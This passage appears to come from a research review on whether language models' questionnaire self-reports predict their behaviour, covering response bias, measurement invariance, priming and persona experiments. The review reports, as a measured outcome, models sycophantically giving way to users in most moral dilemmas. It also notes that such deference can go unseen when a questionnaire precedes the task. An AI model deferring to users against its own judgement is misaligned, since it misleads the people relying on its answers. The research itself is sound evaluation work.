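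Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt item such as "Women are too easily offended" may trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter does not. That would explain why the questionnaires agree, since a model with stronger safety training would score low on all of them. A low score would then also mislead anyone choosing a model, because it would measure how the model handles provocative statements.

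The size of these correlations is very uncertain. The behavioural comparison had 16 models, after the researchers dropped one that followed the task instructions poorly. With so few models, a true correlation of zero could easily produce a measured correlation anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5. Many of the models also belong to the same families, so they are not 16 independent cases. Each questionnaire had only one matching task, and praise for a woman's warmth is an indirect sign of what a sexism questionnaire measures. The evidence that these scores fail to predict behaviour is stronger than the evidence that they predict the opposite.

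### Answers that follow the format

Some answers depend more on a question's layout than on its content. When Jung and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19% of the items on sexism. Changing a colon to a question mark at the end of the prompt had much less effect, and most models answered rephrased items about as consistently as people did.

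Another such effect is a tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Sühr and colleagues measured it by comparing ordinary and reversed items. Once the reversed items' scores are flipped, both kinds should have the same average, so a higher average on the ordinary items is a sign of this tendency. On a five-point scale, the difference would be 4 for someone who strongly agreed with everything. It averaged close to zero among about a million people, but was 0.6 for GPT-4 and about 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The models tended to agree both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted. GPT-4's result was not extraordinary, since 11% of people had a difference at least as large.

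Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, looked for this kind of bias in 56 instruction-tuned models. They split each answer *x* into parts:

*x* = *m* + *k*(*θ* − *m*) + *b* + *ε*.

Here *m* is the midpoint of the scale, *θ* is the respondent's level of the trait, *b* is a general lean towards high or low numbers, and *ε* is noise. The factor *k* is +1 for an ordinary item and −1 for a reversed one. If *F* and *R* are a respondent's average answers to ordinary and reversed items before any correction, the estimates are

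*θ* = *m* + (*F* − *R*)/2 and *b* = (*F* + *R*)/2 − *m*.

Suppose a model averages 4.4 on the ordinary extraversion items and 3.6 on the reversed ones, on a scale with a midpoint of 3. Its estimated extraversion is 3.4, only 0.4 above the midpoint, but its lean towards high numbers is a full point. The lean therefore moves its answers away from the midpoint more than extraversion does.

The same reasoning applies to a whole group of respondents. If they differ mainly in the trait, those with high average answers on ordinary items will have low averages on reversed ones. If they differ mainly in how far they lean toward one end of the scale, the two averages will rise together. For every Big Five trait, the correlation between the two averages was negative among 20,993 people (−0.69 to −0.82) and positive among the models (0.61 to 0.81). Meyer and colleagues estimate that the lean accounted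 for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% between people.

A model's tendency to favour one end of a scale can create a false match between its self-reports and its behaviour, or hide a real one. The card game asks for a number from 0 to 32, so a model that favours high numbers might turn over more cards and also agree more strongly that it is open to new experiences. Openness would then seem to explain the number of cards. In a questionnaire with equal numbers of ordinary and reversed items, this tendency cancels out of the trait score. But the models' scores then cluster near the midpoint, so there is little difference between models to base predictions on.

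The problem is smaller in more capable models. The ten proprietary models leaned less than the 46 open models (1 to 70 billion parameters), though among the open models, greater size alone did little to reduce the lean. The proprietary models leaned about as much as the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and roughly twice as much on openness and extraversion. Findings from small open models therefore probably exaggerate the problem for the strongest models.

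Models still show some individuality after this bias is removed from the data. Kriegmair (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open models repeatedly rate words for qualities such as how strongly each word relates to the senses. On average, 16.9% of the variation in ratings came from individual models' consistent reactions to particular words, clearly more than chance would produce. These reactions don't by themselves show that a model has a broad trait such as agreeableness.

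### Does the same score mean the same thing?

Even an unbiased questionnaire can measure different things in different groups. Psychologists check for this when they take a test from one country to another. They call a test measurement invariant if people with the same level of a trait give the same spread of answers whichever group they belong to. Sühr and colleagues write this as

*F*(*x* | *w*, *v*) = *F*(*x* | *w*),

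where *F* is the distribution of answers *x*, *w* is the level of the trait and *v* is the group. Once the trait level is known, the group should make no further difference. If it does, a 4 for agreeableness from a model can't stand for what a 4 from a person stands for.

One way to check is to see which answers rise and fall together. In people, answers to the 60 items of a standard Big Five questionnaire form five clear groups, one for each trait. Within each group, people who agree with the ordinary items tend to disagree with the reversed ones. Sühr and colleagues collected 100 completed questionnaires from each of three models in each of several settings, mostly with a different persona each time. None of the models' answers formed the five groups, and only GPT-4's showed some separation between ordinary and reversed items.

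These are old models, and a hundred short personas are a poor substitute for a sample of people. Jung and colleagues also cite *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García et al., 2023), which used random personas and found a personality test reliable and valid for 8 of 18 models. Measurement invariance may depend on the model and on how researchers create the variation, so we can't assume it holds for a new model.

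*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that when a human personality test fails on a model, either the test is flawed or personality works differently in models, if they have personalities at all. This affects how to read the relations in *The Personality Illusion* that run opposite to those in people. If an agreeableness score measures agreeableness in a model, a model that scores higher and gives way less is behaving unlike an agreeable person. If the score mostly reflects a tendency to give flattering answers or pick high numbers, there was little reason to expect it to predict giving way, and the relation found in people is the wrong standard. The score could still be useful for prediction, but researchers would have to observe models to learn which behaviour goes with a high score.

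## How the question asked and the conversation shared affect the match

Trait ratings may predict behaviour badly because they describe a model's general personality rather than what it will do in a particular task. A researcher who wants to know how boldly a model will play a card game can ask it about the game instead. Kocielnik and colleagues did this with 11 models, and also varied whether a model could still see its answers while it did the task. Both changes had large effects on the correlations between the models' answers and their behaviour. But some of those correlations depend heavily on how the researchers scored behaviour, especially in the test of implicit bias.

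### Target, action, context and time

Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, described attitudes and behaviours by four elements: the action, its target, the context and the time. They reviewed research on people and found strong relations only where the attitude and the behaviour matched closely in at least target and action. For example, someone's opinion of environmental protection poorly predicts whether they will take their bottles to the recycling point this Saturday. Their attitude to taking the bottles there this Saturday matches the behaviour on all four elements.

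The Theory of Planned Behavior applies this principle. One item for the card game begins "I intend to follow a loss-averse strategy consistently" and then specifies the context, the Columbia Card Task, and the time, the next 20 rounds. The action is playing in a loss-averse way, and the target is the cards. The Big Five questionnaire is used to predict the same behaviour from items such as "worries a lot", which counts towards neuroticism. Predicting a number of cards from that item requires assuming that a worrier worries about imaginary points and that the worry leads to caution.

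Besides intention, the new questionnaire covers attitude to the strategy, perceived control over following it, and social pressure to follow it. Items on social pressure usually mention people who are important to the respondent, but models have no such people, so the researchers asked about expectations from "outside myself". The answers fitted the theory. Attitudes, for instance, correlated with intentions more strongly than they do in people. But instruction-tuned models also give orderly answers to Big Five questionnaires, and those answers predict little of the models' behavior.

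### Two strategies for each task

The four tasks are adapted from *The Personality Illusion*. For each task, Kocielnik and colleagues chose two strategies and wrote a version of the questionnaire about each strategy.

| Task | One version asks about | The other version asks about |
|---|---|---|
| Card game | a loss-averse strategy | a gain-seeking strategy |
| Moral dilemmas (sycophancy) | independent judgement | deferring to the user when uncertain |
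| Confidence ratings ("honesty") | calibrated confidence | keeping confidence stable |
| Pairing words with social groups (implicit bias) | unbiased categorisation | fast, intuitive categorisation |

The "honesty" task measures how a model rates its confidence, so a high score does not mean that the model tells the truth.

Each model did each task 54 times, using 27 combinations of temperature, seed and system prompt with each of the two questionnaire versions. The main behaviour score measures how closely the model followed the strategy in its questionnaire. A model that turns over few cards therefore scores high after the loss-averse version and low after the gain-seeking one.

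No prompt told the models to follow the loss-averse strategy, but 13 items about it can easily work as a suggestion, and the questionnaire for the dilemmas also warns the model that the user may propose an answer. The questionnaire's instructions cast the model as a study participant and tell it not to mention being an AI, so the stated intentions may reflect that role as much as the assistant.

### When the model can see its answers

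When the self-report and the behaviour occurred in the same conversation, the average correlation between them was 0.25. Without the implicit-bias task, where the correlation was negative, the average was 0.40, close to the correlation between people's intentions and their behaviour. In the remaining tasks, the best predictor's correlation with behaviour was 0.67 for confidence ratings, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.22 for the card game. These figures are somewhat favourable because they use whichever predictor did best in each task. Social pressure was expected to be the main predictor of sycophancy, and perceived control the main predictor of card play, but their correlations were only 0.19 and 0.14. Intention was a better predictor in both tasks.

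Models differed widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.75 across its tasks and predictors, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged −0.53, meaning that the more it had endorsed a strategy, the less closely it tended to follow it.

Big Five traits barely predicted behaviour under the same conditions. The best trait in each of the three tasks had a correlation with behaviour of between 0.06 and 0.07. Across all four tasks, three of 88 correlations were significant, and two of those were in the wrong direction.

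The more specific questions may not explain the whole difference. The intention questionnaire also shows the model one of two opposite strategies, so it creates differences in behaviour as well as measuring intentions, whereas the Big Five questionnaire is the same in every run. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is uneven but argue that naming the behaviour is what makes the theory specific. A fairer test of the wording alone would show the model the strategy before either questionnaire.

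The trait ratings also had very little stable variation. When the researchers repeated the questionnaire with the same temperature, seed and system prompt, the two sets of ratings correlated between 0.01 and 0.10, depending on the trait, compared with 0.53 for intention. Agreeableness had a reliability of 0.07, so a model's score differed from run to run mostly by chance. Even a perfect measure of behaviour could not be expected to correlate above about 0.26 with that score, unless the written score itself influenced what the model did next. Kocielnik and colleagues argue that measurement noise does not explain the failure of the Big Five, because ratings on the items for each trait were consistent with one another when models had personas. But this comparison uses runs without personas, so that evidence does not apply to it.

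### One comparison repeated many times

The high correlations for the intention questionnaire also have a weakness. In every task except the card game, ratings plotted against behaviour scores form two clusters, one for each strategy, with no steady trend within them.

Two clusters are enough to produce a high correlation. Suppose that half of a model's runs use each strategy and that, within a strategy, ratings have no relation to behaviour. Let *a* be the gap between the two average ratings and *b* the gap between the two average behaviour scores, each measured in standard deviations within a cluster. The correlation over all the runs is then

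*r* = *ab* / √[(4 + *a*²)(4 + *b*²)].

If both gaps are 4, the correlation is 0.80. If the model gives the higher rating to the strategy it follows less closely, *b* is −4 and the correlation is −0.80.

A high positive correlation of this kind still means that the model more closely followed the strategy it endorsed more strongly. But it is close to a single comparison per model, repeated 27 times with small changes. The confidence interval for the average of 0.40 (0.37 to 0.43) is therefore far too narrow to predict the result for another set of models or strategies.

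For the confidence task, even that single comparison is doubtful. The researchers point out that, unlike loss-averse and gain-seeking play, calibrated confidence and stable confidence are not opposite ends of one scale. A model can have both or neither. Whether it seems to follow one more closely than the other depends partly on how two different kinds of score happen to compare.

The card game has the lowest of the three positive correlations but the best evidence. Ratings and card choices vary together even among runs with the same strategy. The researchers also compared the two versions directly in 297 pairs of runs matched for model and settings. When a model preferred the gain-seeking strategy by a wider margin, the number of cards it turned over also tended to rise more, with a correlation of 0.46.

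### When the model can't see its answers

A company that vets a model with a questionnaire will not paste the answers into every later conversation. In the third experiment, the models therefore filled in the questionnaire in one conversation and did the task in another, with the same temperature, seed and system prompt. The table gives the results for the best predictor in each task. Its last two columns show how ratings and behaviour in the shared conversation correlated with those in the separate ones.

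| Task | Match, shared | Match, separate | Repeatability of ratings | Repeatability of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence ratings | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

Only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive average. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell slightly, from 0.75 to 0.65, and Llama 3.3 70B rose from 0.38 to 0.66. Llama's rise suggests that a visible self-report sometimes disrupts an existing match instead of helping the model to be consistent. Qwen3 235B, whose trait ratings came closest to the human pattern in *The Personality Illusion*, fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Its good result in that paper therefore probably does not reflect a general tendency to act as it describes itself.

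The average correlation of 0.53 that survives for confidence ratings comes largely from three models, with correlations of 0.86, 0.95 and 0.97. Seven of the others were at 0.15 or below. The researchers averaged the correlations with a method that stretches values near 1, which gives the three high ones extra weight. The plain average is about 0.34. The researchers call the result "partial survival", which fairly describes the average, but a typical model showed little match.

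The near-zero average for sycophancy may combine strongly positive and strongly negative correlations from different models. The separate task mentions neither strategy, so the same behaviour counts as a success for one and a failure for the other. Suppose a model rates its intention to judge independently at 6 and its intention to defer at 3. If it never gives way to the user, it has followed the strategy it prefers, and its correlation is +1. If it always gives way, its correlation is −1. The average would be near zero if nearly all the models endorsed independence but only some showed it. This probably explains much of the result, since the models gave way in 55% of dilemmas on average, and several did so in 75% to 100%. If so, a stated intention to judge independently did not help predict which models would do it.

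### Common cause and priming

Kocielnik and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a model's words and behaviour can come to match. Training can shape both the model's self-description and its behaviour, so that they agree because they have a common cause. Text still in the model's context can also influence what the model does next. The researchers call this priming, after the psychological term for the effect of something a person has just seen or heard.

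Separating the conversations removes the questionnaire text but leaves the training unchanged. If a common cause produces the behaviour, the model should behave the same way whether or not it has just answered a questionnaire, whereas if priming produces it, the behaviour should change. For sycophancy, the repeatability figures clearly point to priming. Self-ratings in the two kinds of conversation correlated 0.59, so they had not simply drifted, but behaviour correlated −0.02. For Qwen3 235B the behaviour correlation was −0.96, because the model hardly ever gave way after a questionnaire about independent judgement but nearly always gave way without one. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 showed almost the same reversal.

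On average, models gave way in 0% of dilemmas after the questionnaire about independence, 43% after the one about deferring and 55% with no questionnaire. In the card game, they turned over an average of 8.1 cards after the loss-averse version, 18.9 after the gain-seeking version and 8.9 with no questionnaire. Researchers who ask a model about sycophancy and then measure it in the same conversation could therefore find none, even if the model gives way to most of its users.

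Even the Big Five questionnaire changed behaviour, though it doesn't mention strategy or warn about users who propose answers. After it, models gave way in 17% of dilemmas and turned over 13.2 cards. The researchers suggest that rating oneself makes traits and values more prominent in the text. Alternatively, any long questionnaire might make the model treat the whole conversation as a formal study. Testing models in the same conversation as a questionnaire on an irrelevant subject, such as geography, would help to decide between these explanations.

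The distinction works less well for the other tasks. Behaviour was about equally repeatable in the card game (0.41) and the confidence task (0.45), but the separate-conversation match was 0.12 in the card game and 0.53 in the confidence task, so repeatable behaviour is not enough to preserve a match. The researchers' explanation is that models differ in their attitude to calibrated confidence, and that those with a more favourable attitude also adjust their confidence more reliably. But they calculated each correlation within a single model, so differences between models can't raise it. Their estimate of the relation between models in the separate condition is −0.07, which doesn't support this explanation.

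Stability also does not show that a self-description and a habit share a cause. Different parts of training can produce a self-description and a habit that both persist from one conversation to the next. Assigning personas made self-reports more repeatable but did not restore their lost match with behavior, so it does not settle whether the two share a cause. Kocielnik and colleagues say that locating a shared source would require examining the models' internal activations, which they could not obtain for the proprietary models.

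### Does more intention to be unbiased go with more bias?

The implicit-bias correlation is strongly negative, and it barely changed when the researchers put the self-report and the task in separate conversations. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that models that report a stronger intention to categorise without bias produce more stereotyped word pairs. They compare this to people who try hard to suppress a prejudice and end up showing it more. They count the negative correlation as a form of coherence because they expected it.

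The scoring allows a simpler explanation. Suppose a model rates its intention to be unbiased at 6 and its intention to be fast and intuitive at 3, and its word pairs are equally stereotyped in every run, at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. It scores 0.1 for following the unbiased strategy and 0.9 for following the intuitive strategy, which the researchers treat as the opposite. The higher rating goes with the lower score, so the correlation is −1, although the bias never changed. With the same ratings and a constant bias of 0.1, the correlation would be +1.

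The real models come close to the first case. Switching between the two versions of the questionnaire changed their self-reported attitudes by an average of 2.98 standard deviations but changed their bias by only 0.73. Most models scored near the top of the stereotyping scale in both kinds of conversation. A correlation that comes from a steady preference for the word "unbiased" and a steady level of bias will persist through any change that affects neither, so its persistence doesn't show that one rises with the other.

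Testing whether it does requires looking at the bias itself, without reversing the score for one strategy. The researchers did this with matched pairs of runs and found a correlation of 0.16. When a model preferred the unbiased strategy by a wider margin in one version than in the other, its word pairs were very slightly more biased after that version. The correlation is in the direction they describe, but it accounts for less than 3% of the variation.

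They also propose that the pattern holds between models, so that those with higher intentions overall have more bias overall. They estimate that an intention one standard deviation higher predicts behaviour 0.03 standard deviations lower. This estimate can't test the idea, because the two strategies are scored in opposite directions. A constant bias of 0.9 gives scores of 0.1 and 0.9, and a constant bias of 0.2 gives 0.8 and 0.2. Both pairs average 0.5, so averaging largely removes the differences in bias between models.

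It is therefore hard to justify calling this result coherence. The stated intention gives almost no information about how much bias to expect, whereas a dependable negative relation could still be useful because a researcher could reverse the scale. The result is better described as a one-sided effect, since the questionnaire's wording changes what models report but barely changes their behaviour. This also fits the researchers' suggestion that safety training taught the models to endorse fairness while older associations remained. Those are two influences from training, and they don't obviously share a common cause.

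Research on humans also gives weak support for labelling a negative correlation as expected. Kocielnik and colleagues put the usual correlation between people's stated and implicit attitudes at 0.15 to 0.25, with only occasional reversals, so a modest positive correlation would have fitted the human research at least as well as a strong negative one. The choice of expected direction also affects their summary figures. They report that 41 of 77 correlations were significant in the expected direction, including eight negative ones from the implicit-bias task.

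### From settings to models

The 0.40 for models is an average of correlations calculated within each model, whereas the 0.47 for people describes differences between people. Someone choosing between two models needs a correlation calculated across models.

On that basis, the intention questionnaire's advantage is much less clear. An increase of one standard deviation in intention was associated with an increase in strategy-following of 0.24 standard deviations in the card game, 0.16 in the dilemmas and 0.13 in the confidence task. Only the card game result was distinguishable from zero. The estimates for at least the card game and the dilemmas are probably too low, because opposite scoring cancels out differences between models there as well.

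Big Five self-ratings matched behavior better between models than within them. Models that rated themselves one standard deviation higher on neuroticism took 0.63 standard deviations less risk in the card game, as expected from research on humans. Only one other of the eight trait results was significant, and it linked openness to more bias, the opposite of the expected direction. With only 11 models, the neuroticism result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

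Larger comparisons suggest that a partial match between question and behaviour is not enough for self-reports to predict behaviour reliably. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* reworded questionnaire statements to describe the advice a model gives. For example, a statement about putting oneself in another's shoes when upset became a recommendation that upset people do so. Each statement was the basis for up to 16 scenarios, and three people checked that one of the two possible actions in each scenario supported the statement and the other opposed it. For the comparison with self-reports, the researchers kept only scenarios on which people disagreed, since an obviously right answer could override a model's general tendency. Ranking the 25 models by their self-ratings still often gave a different order from ranking them by their behaviour. Each general statement closely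 matched the action in its scenarios, but it had to cover many different contexts.

Self-reports matched behavior little better when the items were about things that chatbots actually do. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* asked about habits such as adding unrequested disclaimers, with each item in a new conversation. Self-reported verbosity correlated 0.40 with human ratings of the models' replies, but with 25 models even that was not clearly above zero. Self-reported caution correlated −0.14 with those ratings, although caution was the quality that human raters judged most reliably. Agreement ratings and items with four possible responses to a scenario also produced unrelated rankings of the models, even when both concerned the same tendency.

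A model's behaviour also depends on context. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) compared questionnaire scores with choices in concrete scenarios based on the same psychological material, and found an average difference of 22.7 percentage points. Part of that difference may come from putting ratings and choices on one scale. The same model's choices also varied by an average of 23.4 points across four kinds of prompt, which included making a decision in the first person, giving advice and carrying out a task. A model's answer to a question may therefore match the advice it gives users but poorly predict what it does when it carries out the task itself.

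## Personas that change the self-description more than the choice

Correlations between ratings and behaviour depend on differences that happen to arise between runs or models. Researchers can also create a difference by giving a model a persona and seeing what changes. Personas tend to affect how a model describes itself more than what it chooses, but the size of the gap depends on what the persona says and how researchers score the choice.

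### Three adjectives

Han and colleagues reused the moral dilemmas and the card game for their persona experiment because these had given the least expected results when models had no persona. They gave the models an agreeable persona before the dilemmas and a self-regulating one before the card game, each described with three adjectives. One version of the agreeable persona reads "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate", and the self-regulating persona uses words such as "disciplined", "persistent" and "goal-oriented". The researchers varied the adjectives and tried three ways of giving the instruction. The strictest was an order to adopt the identity and keep to it in all answers. They compared the results with those from the same 12 models under ordinary system prompts.

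A logistic regression predicts whether a run had the persona, using either the model's six trait ratings or its behaviour. A large coefficient means that the measure strongly predicts the persona.

| Persona | Measure | Coefficient across the three kinds of instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | self-rated agreeableness | about 3.6 to 4.4 |
| Agreeable | switching to the user's side | about −0.05 to 0.32 |
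| Self-regulating | self-rated self-regulation | about 2.2 to 2.9 |
| Self-regulating | self-rated conscientiousness | about 4.2 to 4.8 |
| Self-regulating | cards turned over | about −0.14 to 0.20 |

A rise of one standard deviation in self-rated agreeableness increases the odds that the run had the agreeable persona at least 36-fold, while the same rise in switching to the user's side increases them by at most 38%. The highest sycophancy coefficient was statistically significant, so under some instructions the persona did make models slightly more likely to switch to the user's side. None of the card game results was significant.

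These coefficients show how cleanly a measure separates runs with the persona from runs without it, not how many points a rating rose. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, a coefficient of 4 corresponds to a shift of about 2.5 standard deviations, and one of 0.32 to about a third of a standard deviation. Instruction-tuned models rate themselves fairly consistently, so even a modest rise in agreeableness can stand out. Switching sides is a noisier measure because a model sometimes gives two different answers by chance, and this noise explains part of the difference between the coefficients.

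The regressions also estimate a single persona effect across all 12 models. If the agreeable persona made some models switch more and others less, the coefficient would be close to zero even though behaviour had changed in most of them. This is plausible because self-rated agreeableness was associated with more switching in the larger models and less in the smaller ones.

The card game is weaker evidence than the dilemmas. A disciplined, goal-oriented player would presumably try to work out the best number of cards, but the prompt already asks every model to maximise its points, so it isn't obvious that the persona should have changed anything.

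The prompt for the dilemmas asks for the answer the model believes is most ethical. A compassionate character might give a different verdict before the user has said anything. The sycophancy score counts only switches, so it would miss that change.

Han and colleagues also report that the self-regulation persona reduced agreeableness and openness, because both had negative coefficients. But the coefficients don't show this, because the regression compares runs with the same scores on the other traits, such as conscientiousness. The negative coefficient for agreeableness means that, among such runs, the less agreeable ones were more likely to have had the persona. That can happen even if the persona raised agreeableness a little and conscientiousness a lot.

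### Thirty characters

The adjective "agreeable" gives a model some idea of how to respond when someone disagrees. Kocielnik and colleagues instead used 30 character descriptions from a collection called PersonaHub, selected to differ in background, occupation and personality. They wanted to know whether a persona could restore the match between questionnaire answers and choices that most models lost when they could no longer see those answers. Using the same character description in both conversations might give a model an identity to carry from one to the next, which changing the temperature or the seed does not.

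The personas did make self-reports steadier. Ratings from shared and separate conversations agreed more closely with personas than without them in 75% of the 44 combinations of model and task, with an average gain in correlation of 0.14. Some of this gain may come from the temperature, which the researchers fixed at 0.2 with personas but allowed to go as high as 0.9 without them.

Personas did not restore the match between ratings and behaviour. A model counted as rescued if its correlation was clearly above zero with personas but not without them. None of the 11 models met this condition, though Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B could not have met it because they already had a clear match without personas. Personas lowered their correlations by 0.25 and 0.15 respectively. For sycophancy, the average correlation rose from −0.07 to 0.09, but this was indistinguishable from no change under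 one of the researchers' two methods of estimating uncertainty. For the confidence ratings, the average fell from 0.53 to 0.38. The correlations for the card game and the word pairs changed little.

Personas can lower the correlation just by spreading out the ratings, even if they don't loosen any connection between intention and behaviour. In most of these tasks the correlation comes mainly from the gap between the two strategies. When that gap is four times the spread within each strategy, as in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.80, doubling that spread in the ratings, with nothing else changed, would lower the correlation to 0.63. Personas did spread out some ratings. In the sycophancy task, the standard deviation of Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings rose by 0.53, one of the largest increases, and this was also the model whose match weakened more.

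Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that a company that customises a model with a persona may get distinct self-descriptions without equally distinct behaviour, but their correlations don't establish this. If 30 characters played the card game in 30 different ways that were unrelated to their stated intentions, the correlation would also be near zero. It is also unclear how a character's occupation should affect the number of cards it turns over. The safer conclusion is that a stable identity is not enough to make a model's stated intentions predict its behaviour in another conversation.

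### Tasks tested on people first

In both experiments, a persona may fail to change a choice because the task has little to do with the trait. Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) tried to rule this out in *ActTraitBench* by testing their tasks on people before giving them to models. Each task concerns one facet, a narrower part of a Big Five trait. In the task for aesthetic sensitivity, a facet of openness, the respondent is buying a plain but functional cup for 99 points. They say how many extra points, from 0 to 99, they would pay for an "Artistic Upgrade Pack" that would make the cup beautiful but no more useful, and then explain the decision in about 50 words.

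GPT-5.4 reads the number and the explanation and scores the facet from 1 to 5. On a sample of 200 responses, its score matched the median of four human raters 64% of the time and was almost never more than one level away. The researchers kept a task only if people's scores on it correlated with their self-reports for the same facet. Eleven tasks passed, with correlations from 0.21 for trust to 0.54 for productiveness. Most of these figures come from 94 people, who took the tests in Chinese.

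These figures are probably somewhat too high. Over three rounds, Yang and colleagues rewrote tasks that had failed and tried them again, which gave weak tasks several chances to pass by luck. They accept that the final set needs testing on new participants.

#### What the gap measures

Before comparing the two kinds of score, the researchers convert the judge's scores so that they follow the distribution of people's questionnaire scores. A score at the 70th percentile of the judge's scores, for example, becomes roughly the questionnaire score at the 70th percentile among people. They then calculate a "knowledge–decision gap":

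*G* = (1/*M*) Σₘ (1/5) Σᵢ (*K*ᵢₘ − *D*ᵢₘ)²

*K*ᵢₘ is the self-reported score for trait *i* in run *m*, *D*ᵢₘ is the score from the decisions, and *M* is the number of runs (three). Squaring makes one large mismatch count for more than several small ones. The human gap was 0.445, or a typical difference of about two-thirds of a point on the five-point scale. Eleven of the 14 models had a larger gap.

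| Respondent | Gap | Self-reported neuroticism | Neuroticism in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.445 | 2.82 | 2.89 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.189 | 3.00 | 2.49 |
| GPT-4o | 0.283 | 2.55 | 3.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.505 | 2.22 | 2.93 |
| GLM-5 | 1.789 | 1.08 | 3.39 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 2.170 | 1.36 | 2.95 |

Qwen3 1.7B, the smallest model, has the smallest gap because it rated itself between 3.00 and 3.17 on every trait and most of its decisions also scored near 3. Self-ratings at the middle of the scale limit how large the gap can be, so a small gap is little evidence that a model describes itself accurately unless its self-ratings also differ from trait to trait. Among the larger Qwen3 models, the gap grew with size, from 0.234 at 8 billion parameters to 1.541 at 235 billion, although these models also differ in how they reason and how their developer trained them.

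The human and model figures measure different things. On average, people's self-reports and decisions differed by no more than 0.18 on any trait, probably because of the conversion. Those average differences alone would give a gap of only 0.014, so nearly all of the human gap of 0.445 comes from individuals whose decisions scored above or below their own self-reports. For GLM-5, the average differences account for 1.74 of the model's gap of 1.79. It describes itself as extremely calm but makes decisions that score as slightly anxious.

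In people, the correlation between self-reports and decisions was between 0.38 and 0.56, depending on the trait. If we had paired each person's questionnaire with a stranger's decisions, the correlation would have been zero. Two scores with the same average, the same standard deviation *σ* and a correlation of *r* have an expected squared difference of 2*σ*²(1 − *r*), so the gap would have been roughly 0.7 to 1.0. Four models had gaps above 1.5, which means their self-reports described their decisions less accurately than one person's questionnaire describes another person's decisions.

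Flattering answers explain part of this, since most models reported less neuroticism than their decisions showed. They don't explain why nine of the 14 models rated themselves as less open than they acted, since openness is an attractive trait. The largest single mismatches also deserve some caution. MiniMax M2.5 was furthest from its self-report on agreeableness, but the two agreeableness tasks, for compassion and trust, had the weakest correlations in people.

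#### High and low personas

Yang and colleagues then told each model to play a character high or low in one trait, with target scores of 4 and 2. For 12 of the 14 models, self-reports came closer to the targets than decisions did. DeepSeek V4 Pro's self-reports were off by 0.12 on average and its decisions by 0.55. In a few models the gaps were nearly equal, as with GPT-4o, whose self-reports were off by 0.48 and decisions by 0.49.

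The same figures show that the personas changed the decision scores considerably. A model that ignored its persona would score the same playing a high character as a low one. Since the targets are two points apart, that score would miss them by at least 1 point on average. All 14 models came closer than that. Their decisions missed the targets by 0.59 points on average, and their self-reports by 0.44. This difference between self-reports and decisions is much smaller than the one in *The Personality Illusion*.

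One reason may be that these tasks give the trait more opportunity to show. Another is that the experiment compares opposite personas, which differ more from each other than an agreeable persona differs from an assistant that is already accommodating. A third possible reason is that the behavioural score uses the written explanation as well as the number. A model playing an art lover can offer 30 points for the upgrade, no more than it would have offered without the persona, and then write about how much it needs beauty at its desk. That explanation is self-presentation, but it can still raise the score for "behaviour". Scores based on the number alone would be a cleaner test and might show a wider difference between self-reports and decisions.

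#### Asking the model to reflect

The researchers also tried to narrow the gap with a prompt that makes the model answer three questions before it decides: what its traits are and how strong they are, which of them the situation involves, and how it should act to stay consistent. The average gap fell from 1.130 to 0.892. Of the 13 models with results for both conditions, the gap narrowed in 12 and widened in Qwen3 8B.

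An improvement in 12 models out of 13 is hard to put down to chance, but its size is uncertain because the experiment used one run per model in each condition. The starting average of 1.130 is also above 0.819, the average for the same 13 models over three runs in the main test, and that difference is larger than the improvement from the prompt.

Most of the reflection prompt's benefit may come from repeating the persona. In a comparison on seven models, a simple persona reminder cut the gap by 0.330 on average, and the full reflection prompt cut it by 0.416. Nearly all of that difference comes from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and without it the average reductions are 0.25 and 0.26. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning made the gap slightly larger.

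The first question in the reflection prompt has the model describe itself just before it acts, much like a questionnaire in the same conversation. When Yang and colleagues had seven models give their self-reports and make their decisions in one conversation, without any reflection prompt, the average gap fell from 0.890 to 0.419. A gap narrowed this way is weak evidence of what the model will do when nobody has asked it to describe itself. The judge also reads the explanation, so a model that has just reasoned about its traits can score better simply by mentioning them.

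### Removing the persona in mid-story

The characters in *ANIMASK* have much fuller personas than those described so far, which were adjectives, short descriptions or a level of one trait. Each character has a card that lists values, habits of speech, relationships and private knowledge, along with rules for how the character reacts in particular kinds of situation. Zhang and colleagues used 20 English short stories published in 2026 and 20 unpublished Chinese drama scripts, and checked that none of the six models playing the characters could recall the texts.

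At 3,846 points where a character made a choice with consequences, the researchers replaced the character's card with the sentence "You are a character in this story" and had the model choose again. The model kept the character's name, location and factual memories and the record of events so far. A judge model placed both the original and the new action on the five-step scale from yielding to crossing a line. Without seeing either action, the judge also named the step that the card called for, sometimes with one neighbouring step.

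The researchers interviewed the characters at five points in each story to check that the persona was still in place. A judge compared the answers with the card, and the average scores for knowledge, relationships and traits ranged from 87 to 96 out of 100. The main analysis uses only the 2,824 choices made by characters that passed this check.

Characters acted as their cards required in 80% to 86% of these choices, depending on the model. But in about three-quarters of them, the model also chose a suitable step without the card. For five of the models, the card led to a different, suitable step in 16% to 18% of choices, compared with 7% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. A researcher who checked only whether characters acted as their personas required would credit the personas with much that the models would have done anyway.

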